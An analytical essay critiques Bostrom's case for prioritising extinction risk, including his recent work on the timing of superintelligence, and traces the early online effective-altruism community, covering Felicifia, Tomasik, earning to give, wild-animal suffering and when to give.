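Bostrom's calculation adds up value across people, so a happy life counts just as much when trillions of others exist. Parfit had shown that if only the total matters, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than billions of people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and admitted that he had failed to find a theory that avoided it and met his other requirements. Bostrom anticipated this objection, replying that his conclusion needs only some significant part of value to add up in this way. That seems right, but someone who cares chiefly about great art and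 science can agree that extinction would be terrible and still have less reason to decide the question by how many people the stars could support.

Bostrom also assumes that later benefits count almost as much as earlier ones. Economists often discount future benefits by a few percent a year. At 3 percent, raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent is worth a delay of about four months, compared with ten million years without discounting. Bostrom thought his argument could tolerate some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny, since even 0.1 percent a year reduces the acceptable delay to ten years.

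Utilitarians have a good reply to this sort of discounting. At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths in five hundred years. If Singer is right that a child's distance from the donor does not matter, it is hard to see why her date of birth should matter. Parfit similarly says that, on the utilitarian principle, it makes no difference when experiences occur or who has them.

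A better reason to discount the future is that it may not happen. Suppose that humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, forever. It can then expect to survive four more centuries. If people eliminated all of this century's risk, they could expect five, a gain of one century rather than a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this criticism in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Bostrom's answer has to be that the danger is temporary. He wrote in 2002 that humanity might be approaching "a critical phase", and hoped that superintelligence would reduce other risks afterwards. But for humanity to expect a billion years, the risk has to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the present risk is high, and Bostrom gives little evidence for it.

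The case for putting extinction first also depends on the future being good. Bostrom says that his category of sudden extinctions assumes it is not worse to be alive. Someone who expects a future full of suffering has no reason to prolong it, and would do better to try to improve it.

Finally, people must be able to change the odds of extinction and know whether they are raising or lowering them. Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book calling for a worldwide ban on developing it, because they expect it to kill everyone. All three want to prevent extinction, but at least one of these recommendations would make it more likely.

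The doubt is weaker for other measures. Mapping asteroids and watching for epidemics are unlikely to make extinction more likely, and Bostrom supported both. Preparing for pandemics also lowers the chance of an ordinary epidemic, so a donor who funds it doesn't have to choose between helping future people and helping living ones.

### Small chances of enormous value

A further problem with expected-value reasoning at this scale is that any speculative benefit can outweigh any certain good if it is large enough. A 1-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁸ lives is worth 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. An undated forum post, *Astronomically astronomical waste*, gives faster-than-light travel and a few other conditions a 1-in-10,000 chance, and raises Bostrom's figure by "about a billion orders of magnitude".

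Bostrom can answer that a risk of 25 percent is not small. He wrote in 2002 that even a 1 percent risk would deserve very serious attention. But one donor's effect on that risk may be tiny, and Bostrom's 2013 argument still relied on small changes in risk, which he said have enormous expected value on many theories of value. Parfit's book suggests a defence. He thought it a mistake to ignore what people do together merely because nobody can perceive each person's share. If ten thousand people can together reduce the risk from 25 percent to 24, each has a reason to help. This answers the worry about small contributions but doesn't help with faster-than-light travel, where the whole effect is improbable.

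Alexandrie and Eden argue that counting future lives can favor bed nets over preventing extinction. Saving a life with nets costs about $5,000. If a donor also provides $40,000 of capital, the amount of capital per person stays the same, and on their reasoning the population is permanently larger. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, each $100 spent on this combination adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. An earlier estimate for $100 spent on preventing pandemics was 2 × 10⁸, about a thousand times fewer. Alexandrie and Eden don't believe their own figure. They call the scheme unconventional and cite a warning by GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky against taking such estimates literally. But anyone who prioritizes preventing extinction because of the size of the future must explain why the same multiplication shouldn't be trusted for bed nets.

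### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss to anyone. The 10³⁸ potential lives then don't count. Bostrom calculated that extinction in 2003 would still have taken some 40 years of life from each of about six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 60 million people, roughly the number who now die in a year. That is a huge benefit, but Bostrom placed it in the same range as ending poverty, hunger or disease. Someone with this view should regard extinction as one of several large concerns, and work on whichever she can contribute to most.

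This holds only if nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the distant future. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people will below 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts fail. If new medicine could stop ageing, some living people might gain enormously long lives, and with each year of delay more of them would die before it arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian must then weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone, and has a strong reason to want technology sooner. A utilitarian who counts possible people should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict.

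Bostrom had noticed this tension a year earlier, in the 2002 paper, but left the question open. He observed that if we judge the future by what it offers people alive now, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation in eighty years would count as a disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

Parfit offers a reason to reject the person-affecting view. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. The policy also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Yet adopting it still seems plainly wrong. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem and concluded that we need a principle that is not about what is good or bad for particular people. He never found one he could accept,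 so a defender of the person-affecting view can reply that Parfit's side has an unsolved problem too.

### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

Bostrom (2026) works out the person-affecting case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that living people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that did what we wanted could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once is then better for them than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so they should accept any risk below 97 percent.

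People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer, but about one in forty of them will die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to wait about nine years and then launch with a 19 percent chance that everyone dies. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best choice is to launch without delay. Discounting and better quality of life change the dates, but long waits remain rare. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should build the technology quickly and perhaps pause briefly before deploying it.

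The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent. Bostrom now puts more emphasis on speed, but he has not withdrawn his 2003 result. He restates it in a footnote to the new paper: on an impersonal view, which counts possible people, very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. He left that side of the question for future work. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered.

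The new calculation also gives some reason to distrust that stance. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the share of humanity that dies, so an event that killed 96 percent of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would count as an improvement. Critics in the discussion also objected that many living people want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom agreed, and said that these preferences would need a separate analysis. If those preferences count, even a morality concerned only with existing people has a reason to protect later generations, whose strength depends on how much living people care.

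## What did utilitarians work out together online before 2009?

In October 2008 Brian Tomasik, a young American utilitarian who then wrote as Alan Dawrst, gave an interview to the blog The Hoover Hog. In *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), he discusses Singer's drowning child, Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a computer simulation, and GiveWell's efforts to help donors find better charities. Singer, Bostrom and GiveWell's founders had worked largely apart, but a small group of people online were reading all of them and using what they read to argue about which jobs to take, whose suffering to count and when to give their money away.

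### The forums

The earliest trace is a 2003 entry titled "EffectiveAltruism", which someone called Anand wrote on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technology. Jeff Kaufman, an early member of the movement, mentions the entry in *When Did EA Start?*, along with a 2007 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist".

Yudkowsky's essay is about scope insensitivity, people's failure to care more when more is at stake. It describes a study in which people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He concluded that an effective altruist has to reason from the numbers, because one struggling bird arouses as much feeling as many thousands.

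The movement probably did not take its name from either text. Kaufman calls the 2007 use a coincidence, and in March 2012 he was still asking what to call the movement. According to Anthis's *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022), "high impact philanthropy" and "rational altruism" were also popular terms before the name stuck.

Tomasik started his own site of essays in 2006 after corresponding with the utilitarian philosopher David Pearce, according to Wikipedia's article *Brian Tomasik*. On September 3, 2006, Seth Baum opened a blog about utilitarianism called Felicifia, named after the felicific calculus, Jeremy Bentham's method for adding up pleasures and pains. By December Baum had replaced it with a group site where others, including Pearce, could post. Activity had died down by August 2008, when Baum asked members what to do with the site, according to *Timeline of Felicifia*,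 which links to archived posts.

Accounts differ on who founded the forum that replaced Baum's group site. Anthis, who joined as a teenager, credits Baum, Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper in one place. Elsewhere he says that Carey and Cooper turned Baum's blog into a forum, which leaves out the group site. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Felicifia*, names only Carey and Cooper, but it cites Anthis, so it may not be independent. The archives are fairly clear that Carey and Cooper built the new forum and that Baum had founded the site it replaced. Cooper was comparing forum software in September 2008, and Carey registered on the new forum on October 5, three weeks before Tomasik.

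Part of that first forum is lost. According to a comment under the post *Felicifia*, Baum later handed over his files and James Evans helped him put the old site back online, but some links are dead because nobody had archived all of it. The new forum survives, though its members also argued by private email. Most of the people who have written its history took part in it. Tomasik kept revising his essays, so the safest evidence of his views before 2009 comes from sources with a fixed date, such as the interview and an article he wrote for his college newspaper.

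### Should an altruist get rich?

One of the group's favourite ideas was earning to give, or choosing a better-paid job in order to donate more. Unger had argued for it in 1996, in chapter 6 of *Living High and Letting Die*. He imagines a senior professor of corporate law who could join a top firm, where she would enjoy her work less but earn far more, and give most of her income to save children's lives. She would still be much better off than many millions of people. Unger concludes that many able academic lawyers do something seriously wrong by staying in their jobs, and says much the same of economists, mathematicians and natural scientists. He thinks young philosophers should look for better-paid fields. Established philosophers may be too old to retrain, but he thinks they should give up metaphysics for applied ethics that does some good, and expect to enjoy it less.

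Unger considers what the professor could give, but not who would take over her post. Gordon Irlam, a software engineer, took up this question in his essay *Making a difference*, last edited in January 2004. Someone who becomes a youth counsellor, he wrote, displaces the next best candidate, who displaces somebody else from another job, and so on, so she does less good than it seems. Some people have skills that employers value highly but that do little for the causes they care about. Irlam advised them to take a well-paid job that does no harm and donate much of the salary.

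Irlam also wrote a "Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy", which ranks causes by how much good a dollar does. Its copyright notice is dated 2005, before GiveWell existed, though the earliest archived copy is from 2008. He seems to have arrived at these methods alone. His essay is older than Tomasik's, and Tomasik does not list him as an influence. Irlam joined the others only later, when he volunteered for Giving What We Can. William MacAskill then drew on Irlam's work for an account of Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet scientist who pressed for the eradication of smallpox, and has apologised for not crediting Irlam.

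Tomasik's debt to Singer is easier to document. At school he belonged to a club that sold pizza to raise money against hunger, and each sale took five to seven hours to bring in about $150. A friend's father earned about $100 an hour, so Tomasik wondered why the club didn't just ask him for an hour and a half's pay. According to an appendix to *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (Tomasik, 2006), he began thinking about who replaces whom in December 2004, and reading Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* the next summer showed him how much money could do. Around the same time he read Jack Norris, a founder of the animal charity Vegan Outreach, who had pointed out that vegans in ordinary jobs could pay for the movement's leaflets.

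In *Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive*, published in his college newspaper on September 20, Tomasik (2007) gave the argument as it then stood. His example is a graduate who wants to work for Oxfam. If Oxfam hires her as a researcher, it turns someone else away, so she adds only the difference between her work and what that person would have done. If she becomes a banker or a corporate lawyer and lives frugally, she might give Oxfam $175,000 a year, enough for two or three researchers it could not otherwise afford.

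Tomasik then works out the value of a whole career. The Fred Hollows Foundation said it could prevent a case of blindness for $25. At that cost, a person who gave away $200,000 a year for 45 years would prevent 360,000 cases, while a nonprofit worker who could spare $30,000 a year would prevent 54,000. Tomasik later decided that $25 was too low to be believable, but a higher cost would reduce both totals by the same proportion.

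This comparison leaves out whatever the nonprofit employee achieves at work. Tomasik meant it to show how valuable that work would have to be. The banker donates $170,000 a year more than the employee, so the employee does more good only if she is worth at least that much more to the cause than the person who would otherwise have her job. Few charity workers are likely to be worth that much more than their replacements. Tomasik allowed that a fundraiser might be, since being slightly better than the next candidate could bring in millions.

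Later versions of the 2006 essay, which he last revised in 2019, weaken the argument. If charities all rank applicants the same way and have a fixed number of posts, a runner-up who loses a post to a strong newcomer takes one at another charity and displaces someone there. This continues until the weakest person the charities would have hired is left without a post. The newcomer therefore adds the difference between her work and that person's, which may be large.

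A donation that pays for a new hire may draw that person away from another charity. In one of Tomasik's examples, a donation lets a charity hire Bob, whose work there is worth 1.3 units. Without it, Bob would have done work worth 1.0 at another charity, which now hires the less able Chris, whose work is worth 0.6. The donation therefore adds 0.9 units of good (1.3 + 0.6 − 1.0). So the case for earning to give is good where charities have plenty of capable applicants but not enough money. Where capable people are scarce, taking a charity job adds more, and funding another position adds less.

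A donor may also lack knowledge. Tomasik thought that business might pay 3 to 15 times as much as charity work, but that one use of a donation could be 20 to 100 times better than another. Someone who studies causes full time might therefore do more good than a rich donor who chooses badly. Tomasik eventually acted on this himself, leaving Microsoft after four years to do research, partly because he had too many questions to answer before he could give well.

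Tomasik also worried that altruists who earn a lot might start to live like their colleagues, and that some jobs do harm. If a banker's job is harmful, the argument that someone else would have done it accounts for only part of the harm. He advised people to avoid the worst industries, naming arms companies and businesses that speed up risky technologies, including AI.

The name "earning to give" came later. Kaufman disliked "professional philanthropy", the term in use in 2012, and Tomasik suggested the new one. In *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), Kaufman took Tomasik's 2006 essay to be the oldest statement of the idea until a reader sent him the passage from Unger. By *History of Earning to Give III* (2013), he had traced the idea back to the eighteenth-century preacher John Wesley, who told Methodists to gain, save and give all they could. The general advice is therefore old, but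 Irlam and Tomasik added the question of what would happen if someone else took the job.

### The suffering of wild animals

Animal campaigners mostly focused on animals in farms and laboratories. In the interview of October 29, 2008, Tomasik argues that far more suffering takes place in nature. He puts the number of insects at 10¹⁸ and multiplies it by the probability that insects can feel pain, which he estimates at about 0.2. Even if that probability were one in a million, the expected number of suffering insects would be a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people.

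To argue that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, Tomasik relied on how they breed, since a count of this kind doesn't show this. The smallest and most numerous animals have far more young than can survive. If a fly lays 500 eggs and the population stays the same size, about two live to reproduce and the rest die early. Tomasik said he would rather not exist than be born a fly, live for a few weeks and die of a spider's venom.

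Some people reply that cruelty is simply part of nature. Tomasik answers that cancer is natural too, and nobody suggests getting used to it. Others think that people should stop causing harm before they worry about harm they didn't cause. He sees this as a concern with one's own moral purity, and thinks people should fix the biggest problems first.

The interview quotes a more practical objection from Singer. He argued that lions play a part in the ecology of their habitat, and nobody can be sure what would follow if people stopped them killing gazelles. Judging by humanity's record, interference would probably increase suffering, but Singer added that it would be right if we could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce suffering in the long run. Tomasik accepted most of this, but thought that there were exceptions and that research could prepare people to act later. As a crude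 example of what was already possible, he suggested paying farmers to switch to insecticides that kill faster and less painfully.

Singer and Tomasik therefore disagreed less about values than about what people know. The weaker part of Tomasik's case is the claim that suffering outweighs happiness, because it depends on whether creatures that live for hours feel anything and on how to weigh their deaths against the survivors' pleasures. A later reply to him, *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, disputes this claim and traces it to work by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng in the 1990s.

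The reasoning about tiny probabilities is also open to doubt. Tomasik, who quotes Yudkowsky's slogan "Shut up and multiply", had also applied this reasoning to religion. He told the interviewer that he had become a Christian because any chance of eternal punishment outweighs a finite loss. The argument for taking insects seriously doesn't depend on such extreme reasoning if they have a one-in-five chance of feeling pain. But if the chance is one in a million, the argument has the same form as the one about hell, and a reader who rejects one has reason to hesitate over the other.

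Few people held this view at the time. In July 2009 Tomasik wrote a longer essay, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009), which advises activists to spread concern for wild animals instead of trying to redesign ecosystems. A Spanish version from the Center on Long-Term Risk cites philosophers' papers on the subject going back to 1984. But on March 2, 2010, a Felicifia member called spindoctor wrote in *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?* (2010) that a couple of pages by "Dawrst" had convinced him, and guessed that fewer than a hundred people agreed.

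### Give now, or invest and give later?

Anyone who plans to earn a lot and donate it has to decide when to give. Unger had also touched on this, writing that people who give promptly should not badly damage their ability to give later. For most of them, he thought, this means little more than staying presentable enough to prosper. But he thought a successful entrepreneur should divide his profits between his business and the needy, perhaps binding himself legally to do so.

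The choice comes down to a comparison. Suppose that money earns a return r for t years, that the donor learns to choose charities k times as effective, and that the same good meanwhile becomes c times as expensive. Then

good done by waiting ÷ good done by giving now = (1 + r)ᵗ × k ÷ c

At 5 percent a year, money grows about 2.65 times in twenty years. If prices triple and the donor learns nothing, waiting does slightly less good than giving now. If she also learns to choose twice as well, waiting does nearly 1.8 times as much good. The formula leaves out the later effects of an early gift. For example, a campaign that recruits activists today may have many more of them in twenty years.

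In his 2007 article, Tomasik recommended that donors who invest before giving choose volatile investments, such as shares in small companies, as long as nothing else counted against them. People saving for retirement avoid risk because losing their last $10,000 hurts more than gaining an extra $10,000 helps. A donor's money goes to causes so large that each dollar does about as much good as the one before, so she should consider only the average return. Suppose a safe investment would leave her with $15,000, and a risky one with either $8,000 or $30,000 at even odds. The risky one averages $19,000, which at $25 a case is enough to address 760 cases of blindness on average, instead of 600.

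GiveWell raised a different kind of objection to waiting in a blog post on April 17, 2007. It argued that a founder who pays for a charity out of his own fortune will do a worse job because he needs nobody's approval. Having to raise money forces a founder to consider other people's criticisms and exposes him to humiliation if he fails. GiveWell therefore objected to treating philanthropy as something for the "second half" of life. This is a good reason not to get rich first and then run a charity alone, but a much weaker objection to investing for twenty years and then giving to an organisation that already answers to others.

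On July 5, 2009, Tomasik explained on the new forum that he had planned to invest his earnings, rather than donate them, until he was "older and wiser", because he was unsure which causes were best. In *Charities* (Tomasik 2009), he now expected to give at least $15,000 a year, for financial reasons he kept private, and asked where it should go. One option was a campaign to extend the American law on humane slaughter to chickens. He supposed that $10 million would raise the campaign's chance of success by 50 percentage points, and that success would do as much good as preventing 50 billion slaughters. On those assumptions, each dollar would do as much good as preventing 2,500 slaughters, compared with at most 358 for Vegan Outreach's leaflets.

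He also considered the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's AI research organisation, and had committed himself to it by August 15. A member called Arepo replied that guessed figures can easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that the institute was far less transparent than Vegan Outreach. Such uncertainty is also a reason not to give at once, since learning more first could be worth a great deal. Tomasik later recommended a compromise, the donor-advised fund, which gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and commits the money to charity, but lets her choose the recipient later.

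### The links to Oxford

The EA Forum's entry on Felicifia lists Toby Ord and Carl Shulman as participants, and Anthis adds MacAskill and a dozen others who stayed involved after 2012. Both lists cover Felicifia's full history, which extends into the 2010s, so they don't show who took part before 2009.

Taking part does not prove influence either. Edward Miller, a Felicifia member, proposed judging causes by "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity", which he had also set out on a blog in 2008. About four years later, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky published a similar test of how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. In the comments on *When Did EA Start?*, a former reader of the forum estimates a 90 percent chance that Karnofsky had not seen Miller's discussion, though he thinks Ord might have passed the idea on in conversation.

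The interview with Tomasik is firmer evidence of contact. He mentions GiveWell and, "hopefully soon, Giving What We Can", which did not launch for another year. On November 8, 2008, Pablo Stafforini, another Felicifia member, recommended Ord's thesis on consequentialism and how people should make decisions in a comment under the interview.
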